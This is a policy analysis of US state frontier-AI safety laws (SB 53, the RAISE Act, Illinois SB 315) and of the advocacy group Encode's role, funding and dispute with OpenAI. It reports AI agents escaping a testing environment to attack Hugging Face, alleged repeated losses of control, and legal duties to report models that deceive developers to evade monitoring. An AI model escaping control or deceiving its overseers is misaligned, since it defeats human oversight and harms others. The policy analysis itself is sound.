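The rewrite tightened one number, lowering the threshold for catastrophic risk from more than 100 deaths or serious injuries to more than 50, so companies have to plan for somewhat smaller disasters. It also blocked cities and counties from making their own rules about how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. Few cities were likely to regulate frontier models anyway, but Encode had spent that spring fighting a federal attempt to put much the same limit on states.

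The Assembly passed the bill on 12 September by 45 votes to 7. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups still opposed it unless Wiener made further changes.

### What Encode says it kept

Revanur is proudest of the rules on models that a company uses only internally. A developer may run its most capable model for months before releasing it, or never release it. If duties apply only at release, the public learns nothing about the risks until then, and a model could get around its developer's controls before anyone outside the company knows it exists.

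Under the signed law, a large developer's safety framework must cover catastrophic risk from internal use of its models, including the risk that a model evades oversight. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, the developer must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use.

Revanur said this was "primarily the result of us really negotiating really hard" against companies that wanted to remove it. The record supports part of that account, since the rule did have opponents and survived. In their letter to the Assembly committee, the Chamber of Commerce and its allies called quarterly summaries unnecessary and warned that criminals or foreign adversaries might get hold of them.

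The co-sponsors wrote in their letter on the bill that the requirement to manage risks from internal use directly mirrored the expert report, so Encode did not come up with it alone. The July version went further and would have required companies to publish their internal assessments. Encode can claim that it helped to save a weaker form of a requirement already in the bill.

Revanur also described the result as a secure channel for employees to raise the alarm about internal models. The law creates one channel for companies to send their summaries to the Office of Emergency Services and another for safety staff to take their warnings to the Attorney General.

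CalCompute survived too, though only as a plan that takes effect if the state funds it. The agency responsible estimated that planning alone would cost $2.5 million. The planning group has 14 seats, including three for labour organisations and three for people such as ethicists and consumer advocates. The group is the only part of SB 53 that gives people from the AI justice side a formal role.

### Three cases under the law

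The law's definitions show how much of Encode's wider agenda it can cover. Suppose a company with more than $500 million in revenue has trained three models above the computing threshold, and each one goes wrong.

The first model screens job applications and rejects qualified Black applicants more often than white ones. Biased hiring falls outside the law's definition of catastrophic risk, which requires mass casualties or more than $1 billion in damage from a single incident, such as an attack with a biological weapon. The company had to publish the model's intended uses at release, which might reveal that it was meant for hiring, but the bias itself triggers no requirements under the law.

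The second is a chatbot that encourages a teenager's suicide, as the mother of Sewell Setzer III alleged in the case to which Encode responded in 2024. One death is far below the threshold for catastrophic risk, and even sixty such deaths would not reach it, because they would be separate incidents. The only provision that might apply is the duty to report "loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury", for which one death is enough. The legislature did not define loss of control, so a lawyer could argue that it covers a chatbot that acts contrary to its safety training. But the phrase more naturally describes a system that its developer can no longer direct or stop, so the company probably has nothing to report.

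The third model gives expert-level help to someone who makes and releases a biological weapon that kills hundreds of people. The law was written for this case. Before release, the company had to describe in its framework how it tests for such abilities and what it does about them, and to publish a summary of the results. Safety staff who saw the danger could have reported it to the Attorney General without losing their jobs. After the attack, the company has 15 days to report it to the state. If it discovers that more people are in imminent danger, it has 24 hours to tell the police or another suitable authority.

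| Duty or protection | Biased hiring model | Chatbot and one death | Bioweapon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cover the danger in the safety framework | No | No | Yes |
| Summarise tests for it at release | No | No | Yes |
| Report the incident to the state | No | Probably not | Yes |
| New protection for safety staff who warn of it | No | No | Yes |
| Fine for the harm itself | No | No | No |

In the last row's scenario, the Attorney General can fine the company only if it hid the incident, made misleading statements about the risk or ignored its own framework. Otherwise, it owes no penalty under SB 53, even after hundreds of deaths. Senator Scott Wiener's office pointed out that the bill creates no new liability for harm, so victims would have to sue under existing law. SB 53 also doesn't forbid the release of a dangerous model, which SB 1047 would have done.

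The company may also have no duty to report if the police arrest the would-be attacker before anyone is hurt, since the relevant definition refers to "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk". The Assembly committee's staff seem to have read the bill more broadly. One example they gave of something a developer would have to report was the discovery that a model had helped develop a bioweapon. It's unfortunate that the wording is unclear, because a regulator would want to hear about near misses.

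The bill does require developers to report one kind of near miss to the state. They must report when a model deceives them to get around their controls or monitoring, if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. Wiener's office called this requirement a world first.

Encode told critics of SB 1047 that other laws should deal with present harms, and the three cases show how completely SB 53 relies on those laws. SB 53 gives a person who loses a job because of a biased model no help beyond whatever the published reports reveal.

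### How much the co-sponsors mattered

Revanur's interviewer at 80,000 Hours raised the sceptical view that Encode had perhaps not made the difference, since SB 53 was weaker than SB 1047 and passed when people were already more alarmed about AI. Revanur called these "fair critiques" and agreed that it "wasn't an against-all-odds victory". She said people in Sacramento were already nervous about reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3, which work through a problem in steps before answering. She also acknowledged that the expert report's recommendations had become the "core bones" of the law.

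The report is the best explanation for the law's general shape. The bill had no transparency duties in May, but about three weeks after the report came out, it had most of the ones that became law. Governor Newsom had commissioned the report, which also made it easier for him to sign the bill. In his office's announcement, Cuéllar, Li and Chayes said the law "moves us towards" the principles in their report.

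The working group's report doesn't explain the bill's details nearly as well. The group favoured third-party assessment, but the audits were dropped from the bill. It also cautioned against using company size to decide which developers are covered, since small firms such as China's DeepSeek can build powerful models, but legislators responded to opponents by raising the revenue threshold fivefold. Business groups then quoted the report's warning back to them. These questions were settled by bargaining, so a co-sponsor with a seat in the negotiations could have influenced the outcome.

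Anthropic endorsed the bill on 8 September, three days after the concessions, and was the first large AI company to do so. Its public support therefore can't explain the July version, and probably mattered more for the governor's decision. KQED thought it might help convince him. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told KQED that SB 1047's tests had seemed too rigid, while SB 53 required transparency that his company already practised. In its letter to the Assembly, Anthropic argued that without a law, competition could tempt companies to cut back their safety work. The endorsement was not much of a sacrifice, because a company that already pays for such work benefits when its rivals have to, but it made it harder for others to argue that the bill was unworkable.

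Encode may have made a bigger difference in Washington. Shortly before the July amendments, the US Senate dropped a proposal to block state AI laws for ten years. The proposal would have threatened SB 53 whatever happened in Sacramento. Encode called itself "instrumental" in the opposition and cited five open letters representing more than 150 organisations and 850 parents. That is the group's own assessment, but the letters are at least evidence of a large effort.

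This suggests that California would probably have passed some transparency law in 2025 without Encode. Newsom had asked experts for a framework, they had supplied one, and Wiener was determined to try again. Revanur's best reply is that SB 1047 led Newsom to convene the experts. That is true, but Encode shares the credit for that bill with others, too.

The claim about internal models is narrower and more believable. Industry attacked several provisions in the final weeks, and this one survived even though the audits were dropped, so someone must have defended it. But Wiener and the other two co-sponsors had the same reasons to defend it as Encode did, and no independent account of the negotiations has turned up. The evidence for Encode's share of the credit is mostly Revanur's own account.

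### The law's first year

SB 53 took effect in January 2026, but the first official figures on incidents and whistleblowers are not due until 1 January 2027. Until then, the best evidence of how well the law works is a single episode.

In July 2026, agents running on experimental OpenAI models got out of a testing environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents, according to the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. OpenAI said it found out only when Hugging Face told it. This loss of control involved unreleased models and was very close to what Encode had wanted the law to address.

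SB 53 did not cover the attack on Hugging Face. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reported that Wiener considered this a mistake. The law probably excluded the attack because it counts a loss of control as a reportable incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, and nobody was physically hurt. The July 2025 version also counted damage to "rights in money or property", but that wording was dropped in September 2025, in one of the less noticed concessions. If Hugging Face lost money because of the attack, the July version would probably have required a report.

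In August, OpenAI said SB 53 should "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). The company had opposed the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). It had also subpoenaed Encode while the bill was under negotiation.

Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation that month and subpoenaed OpenAI around the end of September. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) said the state was also monitoring the wider industry's compliance with California laws. Bonta sued in mid-November. The complaint's title page cites the state's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, both much older than SB 53.

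Bonta alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its internal policies, and that it admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but refused to give full details. These are one side's claims in a lawsuit, but if the number is right, the reporting rules probably miss most of what a regulator needs to know. The state had to subpoena information that a broader duty to report would have supplied automatically.

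Encode's main achievement is even harder to assess. OpenAI should have been sending to the state summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from its internal models. The law keeps these summaries confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether they contained any warning of an escape like the one in July, or whether anyone in the state government read them closely.

A lack of money and expertise may also limit enforcement. Before the bill passed, the state's Department of Justice estimated that it would need eight more staff, at about $2 million a year, and could not absorb the cost. Revanur said in 2026 that the critical question was whether the offices enforcing the new laws would have enough experts and resources, and that Encode was working on this in California and New York. *Trust but Verify*, a 2026 Carnegie Endowment report by Ziosi, Cuéllar and others, argued that how California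 carried out the law would affect AI governance across the United States and abroad. Newsom's signing statement described the law as a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

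## The RAISE Act and Illinois: influence without formal sponsorship

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act on 12 June 2025, more than three months before Governor Newsom signed SB 53. The bill was stricter than SB 53, but Governor Kathy Hochul signed it only after legislators agreed to bring it close to California's law. In July 2026 Illinois went further than either state by requiring yearly audits. Encode counts all three laws as wins, but it had no formal role in New York or Illinois, so its influence there is much harder to trace.

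### Three versions of the RAISE Act

Assemblymember Alex Bores has a master's degree in computer science and worked in the technology industry before entering politics. In an interview for Tech Brew's *New York could be on the verge of a milestone AI safety*, he said he sent a first draft of the RAISE Act to all the major developers in August 2024 and another version that December, and collected their edits each time. Senator Andrew Gounardes introduced the Senate bill in March 2025, and the sponsors amended it in May and June.

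The table compares the bill as introduced, the bill as passed and the law as amended in 2026. The first two columns follow the texts the New York State Senate published. The third draws on the New York State Senate's *An act to amend the general business law* (2026) and on *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), a comparison by the law firm Cooley.

| Provision | Introduced, March 2025 | Passed, June 2025 | Amended, March 2026 |
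|---|---|---|---|
| Companies with the full duties | Over $100 million spent on computing power to train frontier models | The same | Over $500 million in annual revenue |
| Models that pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Release forbidden | Release forbidden | No ban |
| Outside audits | Yearly | None | None |
| New whistleblower protection | Employees, contractors and unpaid advisers | None | None |
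| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 72 hours | 72 hours, or 24 if lives are in imminent danger |
| Maximum penalty, first and later violations | 5% and 15% of training costs | $10 million and $30 million | $1 million and $3 million |
| Start | 90 days after signing | 90 days after signing | 1 January 2027 |

The March bill contained the audits and a whistleblower section. The June text has neither, so legislators had dropped both before Hochul began to negotiate. Bores was still taking comments from developers that spring, but he didn't say who asked for these two cuts. Cooley and the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) nevertheless describe the audits as part of the law that New York first passed.

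The ban on dangerous models was the strictest rule left in the June bill. The bill defined "deploy" to include a company's own use of a model, except for training and testing, so the ban covered more than public releases. Under the amended law, a company may use or sell such a model if it follows its published safety framework. In exchange, New York adopted California's rule on reporting risks from internal use.

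The change in the definition of an incident is less conspicuous but may matter as much. Under the June bill, a developer would have had to report a critical failure of its controls, or a model that acted without a user's request, if the event gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, even if nobody was hurt. The amended law uses California's wording, which requires physical injury and so did not cover the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. The June text would have been in force by then and would probably have required a report within 72 hours, if the models came under New York's jurisdiction.

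### Why Hochul changed the bill

A New York governor can sign a bill after agreeing with legislators on changes that they will enact the next year. Hochul signed the RAISE Act this way on 19 December 2025. In her memorandum, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected to "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity".

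That was a fair criticism of some of the text. The bill required protections that would "appropriately reduce" risk, without saying how much reduction was appropriate. Ranjit Singh of the research institute Data & Society similarly said in Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch* that much would depend on how the attorney general interpreted "reasonable". But vagueness is no reason to cut the maximum penalties by 90%. Phillips-Robins and Singer (2026), in *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California on Frontier AI*, thought a likelier motive was that California's approach would provoke less resistance from industry.

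Transformer found that the American Innovators Network, a lobbying group backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, had spent more than $100,000 on digital advertising against the RAISE Act and other New York bills. The group had also signed lobbying contracts worth more than $250,000 that year.

Hochul's version is stronger than California's law in a few respects. It creates an enforcement office in the Department of Financial Services, funded by fees on developers. The office can make rules, including new reporting requirements, so it might be able to fix the definition of an incident without waiting for the legislature. Developers must also tell the state who owns them.

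### What Encode did in New York

The clearest record of Encode's support is a statement from Adam Billen, its vice-president for public policy, in the International Association of Privacy Professionals' *NY sends AI frontier model bill to the governor's desk*. Billen said the bill would prevent a repeat of social media, on which lawmakers passed no significant legislation. He praised the legislature for protecting New Yorkers from AI harms "rather than waiting until they’re already here". Gandhi had made the same argument for SB 1047 a year earlier.

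The evidence for anything beyond public support is thin. Revanur told 80,000 Hours that she was proud to see the California and New York laws pass, but she credited the legislators with leading the work. She also said that organisations in other states don't usually get the inside role that co-sponsors have in California. Bores said developers, investors, start-ups and academics had commented on or supported his bill, and didn't mention Encode. That omission proves little, since he was answering a question about industry opposition. The sponsors named no outside supporters in their release when Hochul signed the bill.

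Encode may have helped with drafting or lobbied legislators privately, but none of these accounts shows that it did. Its lobbying disclosures and any memo of support it sent to legislators would be better evidence. It is also unclear whether Encode signed a coalition letter to Hochul in November 2025. The Tech Oversight Project (2025), a group that campaigns against the power of large technology companies, quoted the letter without listing its other signatories.

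Encode's later work on enforcement may matter more. New York's new office depends heavily on having enough experts and money, so Encode could still have a considerable effect there, even if it had little to do with the RAISE Act's text.

### The other young campaigners

After the state Senate passed the bill, Accountable Tech (2025), another group critical of the large technology companies, announced that "youth activists from across the country" supported it. The group named no activist or youth organisation and gave none of their arguments. It may have had Encode in mind, among others, since Encode fits the description and publicly backed the bill that month. The phrase "from across the country" suggests that many of the activists were not New Yorkers.

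Tech Oversight Project's *New York Parents, Young People Mount Final Push* (2025) excerpts an opinion article that two young supporters, Matthew Steves and Kate Francke, published in the Buffalo News on 14 December 2025. They wrote that as students they have to follow rules and answer for breaking them, and asked Hochul to hold AI companies to "the same standards of accountability". The excerpt doesn't connect them with any organisation. Their article appeared six months after Accountable Tech's statement, so we can't use it to identify the activists from June.

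The students' argument differs from Revanur's claim that young people deserve a say because they will live longest with the results. Anyone who has to follow rules could make it, and it would apply to a biased hiring model as well as to a bioweapon. It is about fairness, a topic that had largely disappeared from Encode's own publications by then.

### Bioweapons, children and corporate power

Supporters described the same bill in very different ways, depending on who they were.

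| Message | Who used it | What the June bill did about it |
|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | Gounardes, Bores and Spence, Accountable Tech | Central to the bill |
| Automated crime | Gounardes, Accountable Tech | Covered if the damage was large enough |
| Children's safety | Parents, Gounardes | Nothing specific |
| Corporate power | Tech Oversight Project, Accountable Tech, both legislators | Duties for the largest developers only |
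| Failure to regulate social media | Encode, the November coalition, Bores and Spence | An argument for acting early |

The two legislators used almost all of these messages. In July 2025, Gounardes and Bores (2025) cited a warning by the head of OpenAI about AI's ability to create biological threats in *Sam Altman is Right*. This was clever because companies could hardly dismiss as science fiction a danger that their most famous executive had just described. In June, Gounardes (2025) had asked parents in *Sen. Gounardes’ AI Safety Bill Passes the State Senate* whether they would let a child ride in a car with no seatbelt. His office's background notes to that release cited OpenAI's finding that its newest model was "on the cusp" of helping novices reproduce a known biological threat.

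In *RAISE Act will protect New Yorkers from unchecked AI*, Bores and Spence (2025) made organised labour's case for the bill. Wayne Spence leads a union of state employees, and they compared the bill with building codes and with inspections for asbestos and lead. The comparison suits a safety law, but building inspectors come from outside, and the version of the bill they were defending no longer required an outside auditor.

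The most striking campaigners were the more than 150 parents who asked Hochul on 12 December to sign the bill without changes. Some had "lost children to the harms of AI chatbots and social media", according to The Verge's *Parents call for New York governor to sign landmark AI safety bill*. Yet a chatbot that encouraged one child to commit suicide would have fallen far short of the June bill's threshold for critical harm. The parents apparently knew the bill was limited, since they called it "minimalist guardrails" and stressed that it covered only the largest companies. They also complained about those companies' lobbying, and people who think a company has already harmed their child have good reason to want it under some legal duty. This is Encode's common-cause argument, and it is more persuasive coming from the parents than from Encode. Hochul signed the bill a week later, but with changes.

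Bores was more careful than some of his allies about what the bill would do. He told Tech Brew that it addressed only part of the problem and that he and his colleagues had other bills on deepfakes, data transparency and the workforce. Gandhi had said much the same to SB 1047's critics.

Gounardes used one argument that would have been awkward for Encode. He said that the biggest investors in AI were "the same people who bankrolled Donald Trump's campaign", according to Route Fifty's *‘Little tech’ lobby starts campaign against AI regulation bills* (2025). That argument might work well with Democrats in New York, but Encode was by then describing its policies as bipartisan and needed Republicans in Congress to protect state AI laws.

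### Illinois requires audits

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315 on 6 July 2026. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes it as modeled in significant part on SB 53 and the RAISE Act. The main addition is a yearly independent third-party audit, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large developer, whichever is later. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the law sets requirements for auditors' competence and conflicts of interest, and developers must publish the audit reports but can redact them.

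Illinois also went beyond California on whistleblowers. A large developer must give employees an anonymous way to report concerns internally, update them monthly on its response, and send its directors a quarterly summary.

TechNet, a trade group, objected that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards, the Springfield Business Journal reported. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights replied that the industry had until 2028 to develop such standards and that the audit was modest. An auditor will check whether a company follows its own framework but won't judge the quality of the framework or the safety of the model.

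The second half of that reply is also the audit's main weakness, because a company that promises little can easily pass. The center gives "we may also solicit external expert input" as an example of a promise that nobody can audit. If regulators tolerate wording like that, audits could encourage companies to make their frameworks vaguer.

OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the bill, which passed the House unanimously and had only five opponents in the Senate, according to the Daily Herald. This was a change for OpenAI, which had opposed audits during the debate over SB 53, as Revanur's interviewer recalled. Revanur thought that OpenAI's employees had started to notice and complain about their company's lobbying, that pressure from civil society was having some effect, and that the company had realised its earlier hostility wasn't working. She didn't attribute the change entirely to Encode's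 relationship with OpenAI.

A less flattering explanation is that the audit was only a small burden on OpenAI. The website AnIntent reports that the company had earlier backed a separate Illinois bill to shield AI developers from liability for catastrophic harm. If so, OpenAI may have been willing to accept audits because it cared much more about lawsuits. That would be consistent with Wiener's statement that the fundamental objection to SB 1047 was to liability.

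Encode's part in Illinois is even less clear than in New York. Revanur said that "our job has been easier in Illinois" because of California, which implies that the group worked on the bill, but she didn't describe the work. The Illinois Senate Democrats' announcement, *Edly-Allen's landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks*, quotes supporters from Anthropic and the Transparency Coalition but doesn't mention Encode.

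### Does each state law make a stronger one easier?

Revanur's interviewer suggested that SB 53 might have done harm by setting a low bar for other states and for Congress. Revanur answered that the standard "can totally keep rising", and that Illinois had required audits even though California hadn't. She argued that legislators elsewhere feel safer once one state has passed a bill despite lobbying and its governor has won praise for signing it, and that they can then copy the law and add to it.

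| Provision | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty for a repeat violation | $1 million | $3 million | $3 million |
| New whistleblower protection | Yes | None | Yes, with more duties for employers |
| Outside audits | None | None | Yearly, from 2028 |

The three laws get stricter overall, although New York's protects whistleblowers less than California's does. (Phillips-Robins and Singer note that existing New York law may already protect some of them.) New York enacted its law after California, but its legislators had already passed a stronger bill when Newsom signed SB 53. California's law therefore couldn't have helped them write that bill, though the long fight over SB 1047 may have.

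SB 53 did help the effort to pass a law in New York. On the day Newsom signed it, Gounardes and Bores (2025) used *California Shows Commonsense AI Safeguards are Possible* to call on New York to follow. Transformer reported soon afterwards that insiders thought an outright veto was now especially unlikely. But SB 53 also gave Hochul a weaker text to substitute for the bill on her desk. Tech:NYC, a technology industry group, welcomed the alignment with California and thanked her in its *Statement Following the Signing of the RAISE Act* (2025). SB 53 therefore probably raised the chance that New York would enact some law but lowered the chance that it would be a strong one. Revanur could reply that without SB 53 Hochul might have vetoed the bill or weakened it even more, and nobody can rule that out.

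Illinois is better evidence for her claim, because legislators there started from the other two laws and added audits, which both states had dropped. Still, it is one case, and OpenAI's change of position may have mattered more than California's example. How much Illinois raised the standard also depends on which bill it is compared with. It went further than SB 53, but SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed, would have required audits from 2026, two years earlier than Illinois will.

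States that copy a law also copy its mistakes, as New York did with the definition of an incident. But Phillips-Robins and Singer saw a benefit in copying, because nearly identical laws weaken the technology industry's main argument for preemption, which is that companies can't cope with a patchwork of state laws. They noted that legislators in Michigan and Utah had introduced bills that overlapped with SB 53. Every improvement a state makes on its own, such as Illinois's audits, slightly strengthens the industry's argument.

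Revanur wants Congress to pass a law stronger than any of the three, and she thinks the state laws give opponents of preemption something to bargain with. Bores also hopes for a federal standard, and said it would be "a failure" if the RAISE Act were still the only one in five or ten years. Congress could instead adopt something like SB 53 and override everything else. If it did so before 2028, Illinois's audits might never begin.

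## Members, money and allies

In 2024, Encode based its claim to lawmakers' attention on its roughly one thousand student volunteers. Two years later, it had ten paid staff and worked mainly through alliances with other organisations, including conservative family groups, and with parents whose children had died. Lawmakers who hear from Encode now have more reason to ask who pays its staff and what its allies have agreed to than how many students it represents.

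### The volunteers and what replaced them

InfluenceWatch, a conservative website that profiles advocacy groups, reported in October 2023 that Encode Justice had more than 600 high school and college volunteers in over 40 states and 30 countries. Encode Justice put the number at nearly 900 in its letter to Congress that month. Neither explains how active a student had to be to count as a member.

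Some volunteers ran phone banks on weekends. Others contacted high school teachers and offered to give talks on the risks of AI, and the California chapter recorded a podcast about discriminatory algorithms. By April 2023 the group had given workshops to more than 15,000 students.

Revanur told 80,000 Hours that it was "really hard to translate that into genuine political outcomes". The network could get many people to call their members of Congress, but she decided that the results didn't justify the effort of organising unpaid students. She gave no figures. Her conclusion is plausible for a bill like SB 53, where the disputes were over revenue thresholds and the definition of an incident, and a lawyer who could attend every negotiation was probably as useful as a great many phone calls. It is less convincing for the workshops, which were meant to teach students about AI.

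Encode's 2026 homepage lists ten staff. Seven work in Washington, D.C., including a general counsel and a senior policy counsel, and a director of California policy works in Sacramento. The founder, Revanur, who is in her early twenties, is still president, but Encode no longer presents itself as having a young membership. The homepage doesn't mention members or call the organisation youth-led.

Encode now helps groups that already have firm views reach lawmakers. These groups include child-safety organisations and mothers who lost children to AI companions. Revanur said she was wary of playing up "support that might not actually be there". But although Encode was founded to get young people a hearing, it now often relies on adults to describe what AI has done to the young.

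### Other youth groups

The youth group closest to Encode is Design It For Us, which first focused on social media. According to an article on Encode's website, the group grew out of a successful campaign for the California Age Appropriate Design Code, a state law on children's online privacy. Zamaan Qureshi and other activists launched it at the end of March 2023, with Frances Haugen, the Facebook whistleblower, on its advisory board. Its first programme was a five-part platform for protecting young people online, according to The Up and Up's *'This is an attempt to protect the next generation'*.

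In the spring of 2024 the group added an AI platform with seven principles, listed in The Up and Up's *Youth-led coalition of digital natives launches 'AI Policy Platform' ahead of 2024*. They make companies responsible for safety, call for strict transparency and reporting, target the industry's business model and ask for "a meaningful seat at the table" for young people. Others concern AI in classrooms and the replacement of human skills. None of the seven refers to catastrophic risk. Neha Shukla, a core team member, spoke instead about algorithmic discrimination and teenagers' mental health, and Qureshi spoke about slightly altered videos of political candidates that viewers would not recognise as fake.

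The group and Data for Progress, a liberal think tank, also polled likely voters and found that 67% wanted safety checks and third-party testing of tools such as Snapchat's chatbot before people used them. The sample covered voters of all ages, so the poll doesn't show what young people in particular thought.

Design It For Us has ties to Encode. Revanur had served on its core team, and it signed *AI 2030*, as did another youth-led group, Voters of Tomorrow. Qureshi called the two programmes "complementary". By September 2026 Design It For Us had also signed a letter to the leaders of the US Senate, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), a technology policy non-profit. The signatories wrote that the most advanced systems present "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential risks to humanity". This goes far beyond the group's platform on classrooms and business models,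 although signing a joint letter commits a group to much less than writing a programme does.

Design It For Us and the Young People's Alliance, another youth organisation, have no known position on SB 1047, SB 53 or the RAISE Act. The campus AI safety groups at Harvard and MIT supported SB 1047. The Harvard group later co-sponsored a talk by Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, on state AI laws and the fight over preemption. Only people with a Harvard ID could attend. A campus group like this can offer Encode an informed audience and perhaps future staff, but it does not replace the mass membership Encode gave up.

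The combination of concerns that Encode argued for in 2023 has since appeared in another youth programme. *Youth-led AI safety group demands protections for young users* (Gold, 2026), a Semafor report, describes a group with four main goals: preventing catastrophic risk, letting states pass their own laws, protecting people from digital fakes, and designing products that help and protect users. Design It For Us could have set the last two goals in 2024, and the first two match Encode's priorities in 2026. The description would fit more than one organisation, but if the group has no close ties to Encode, its programme suggests that younger campaigners now find it natural to campaign on bioweapons and deepfakes together.

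### Who pays for Encode

Encode has listed its funders on its website at least twice. InfluenceWatch copied the October 2023 list, and the 2026 homepage has a newer one.

| Funder | October 2023 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| America's Promise Alliance | Named | Named |
| We Are Family Foundation | Named | Named |
| Omidyar Network | Named | – |
| Princeton Prize in Race Relations | Named | – |
| Responsible Technology Youth Power Fund | – | Named |
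| Archewell Foundation | – | Named |
| Heising-Simons Foundation | – | Named |
| Future of Life Institute | – | Named |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | – | Named |

Both lists also mention individual donors. According to InfluenceWatch, Encode's main early funder was the Omidyar Network, founded by the eBay billionaire Pierre Omidyar. A 2024 interview that Encode republished still described the group as funded by organisations connected to him. The 2026 list omits the Omidyar Network, but it gives only examples, so the omission doesn't prove that the network's support ended.

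Neither list gives amounts, so the lists can't show whether one donor paid for most of the work. In 2023 Encode Justice was also a project of Future Incubator, which provides fiscal sponsorship to youth activist groups. Under fiscal sponsorship, an established organisation handles a project's money, and the project normally files no tax return of its own.

Critics have suspected different outside influences on the group. InfluenceWatch stresses the "left-leaning" Omidyar money and describes the group's aim as governance and "censorship" of AI. OpenAI seems to have suspected Elon Musk's influence, and its suspicion led to the subpoena described below. A broader version of the charge concerns the whole AI safety movement. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that wealthy technology donors had spent hundreds of millions of dollars over a decade on non-profits and grants urging elite institutions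 to take existential risk seriously. On that view, the group's focus may have moved from biased algorithms to bioweapons simply because funding was available for the latter.

The simplest reading of the dates is that Revanur changed her mind before the safety money came. When InfluenceWatch consulted Encode Justice's list of funders on 12 October 2023, the list included no organisation known mainly for work on catastrophic risk. Thirteen days later the group publicly changed its aims, publishing a joint letter with the Future of Life Institute that asked for licensing tests for loss of control and weapons of mass destruction. However, the list may have been out of date, and a student group might reasonably hope that a joint letter would lead to a grant.

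Encode's ten professionals cost far more than a network of unpaid students, and the donors who paid for them also affected which parts of the old programme it could afford to continue. If AI safety donors pay for lawyers who understand frontier models and nobody pays for work on courtroom algorithms, the courtroom work will shrink even if everyone at Encode still believes in it. The 2026 list of funders includes general youth and technology funders as well as safety ones, which suits a group that works on both AI justice and catastrophic risk, but without the amounts it is impossible to tell how the balance affected its staff's time.

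Encode answers questions about its funding with a short homepage statement that it does not accept money from corporations, foreign governments or "executives at top AI companies". This policy rules out the most obvious conflicts of interest, but not gifts from AI companies' investors or ordinary employees, and it can't rule out money that passes through a foundation first. It also doesn't address the charge that donors with strong views about catastrophic risk influence what Encode works on, since the ban mostly doesn't cover those donors.

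The politicians Encode supports have benefited from company money too. Alex Bores, the assemblymember behind the RAISE Act, narrowly lost a Democratic primary for Congress in June 2026. Leading the Future, a network of super PACs (which can spend unlimited sums on elections), spent $8 million against him. Its funders included OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. Rival super PACs spent more than $18 million on ads for Bores, according to a Politico article on Encode's website. Roughly $12 million of that came from Public First Action, a network with ties to Anthropic.

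Calvin argued that Leading the Future entered the race as "a genuinely frightening force" and left it unable to scare politicians. Adam Kovacevich, who heads an industry group, replied that "You only need to spin when you don't succeed." Calvin may be right about the effect on other candidates, but supporters of regulation outspent their opponents by more than two to one. About two-thirds of the supporters' money came from a network linked to a company that the RAISE Act regulates.

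### The OpenAI subpoena

Encode's dispute with OpenAI began with a lawsuit by Musk, who co-founded OpenAI in 2015 and later started a competitor, xAI. Musk was suing to stop OpenAI from restructuring as a for-profit company. In late December 2024, Encode filed an amicus brief, a submission from someone who isn't a party to the case, asking the court to block the change. Revanur said the restructuring seemed contrary to OpenAI's founding charter, and that Encode had doubts about who would control the new company and how much its non-profit foundation would receive. Encode also helped lead Not For Private Gain, a campaign on the same subject.

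By late summer 2025 Encode was also in conflict with OpenAI over SB 53, which was in its final negotiations. Revanur said that OpenAI no longer formally opposed the bill but was still lobbying against it. One evening a sheriff's deputy served Calvin with a subpoena (a legal demand for evidence) from OpenAI at his home, while he was having dinner with his wife. OpenAI also served Encode at its corporate address. Revanur said that such notices usually go only there, and that serving a general counsel personally was "very much nonstandard".

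She didn't list the documents OpenAI wanted, but she said the staff feared that the company would get access to their text messages and that their conversations with legislators about the bill would leak. Politico reported, in another article on Encode's website, that OpenAI had subpoenaed Calvin over his work on SB 53.

OpenAI called the subpoena "routine litigation". Calvin's Twitter thread about his experience drew 6 million views and a long public reply from Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer. In her own public statement, Revanur conceded that it was reasonable for OpenAI to worry about collusion, presumably with Musk, which suggests that this was the company's concern.

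OpenAI had some reason to suspect that Musk was funding Encode's briefs against it. Encode had intervened on Musk's side of the case, and it receives money from the Future of Life Institute. Reuters had reported in 2023 that the Musk Foundation was a major donor to the institute. But this indirect link doesn't show that Musk directed Encode, which wanted AI companies held accountable and so had its own reasons to object to the restructuring.

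Musk's possible role also explains only part of what OpenAI did. If Politico was right that the subpoena concerned Calvin's work on SB 53, OpenAI was asking about a bill that would also regulate its competitors and that Encode had been working towards since before the brief. Revanur did not claim to know the motive, but she pointed to the "confluence of factors" that summer and said she had wanted the public to know about a "potential use of intimidation tactics". Whatever OpenAI intended, a demand for evidence in the last weeks of a negotiation takes up a small group's time and could make a legislator hesitate to write to its lawyer.

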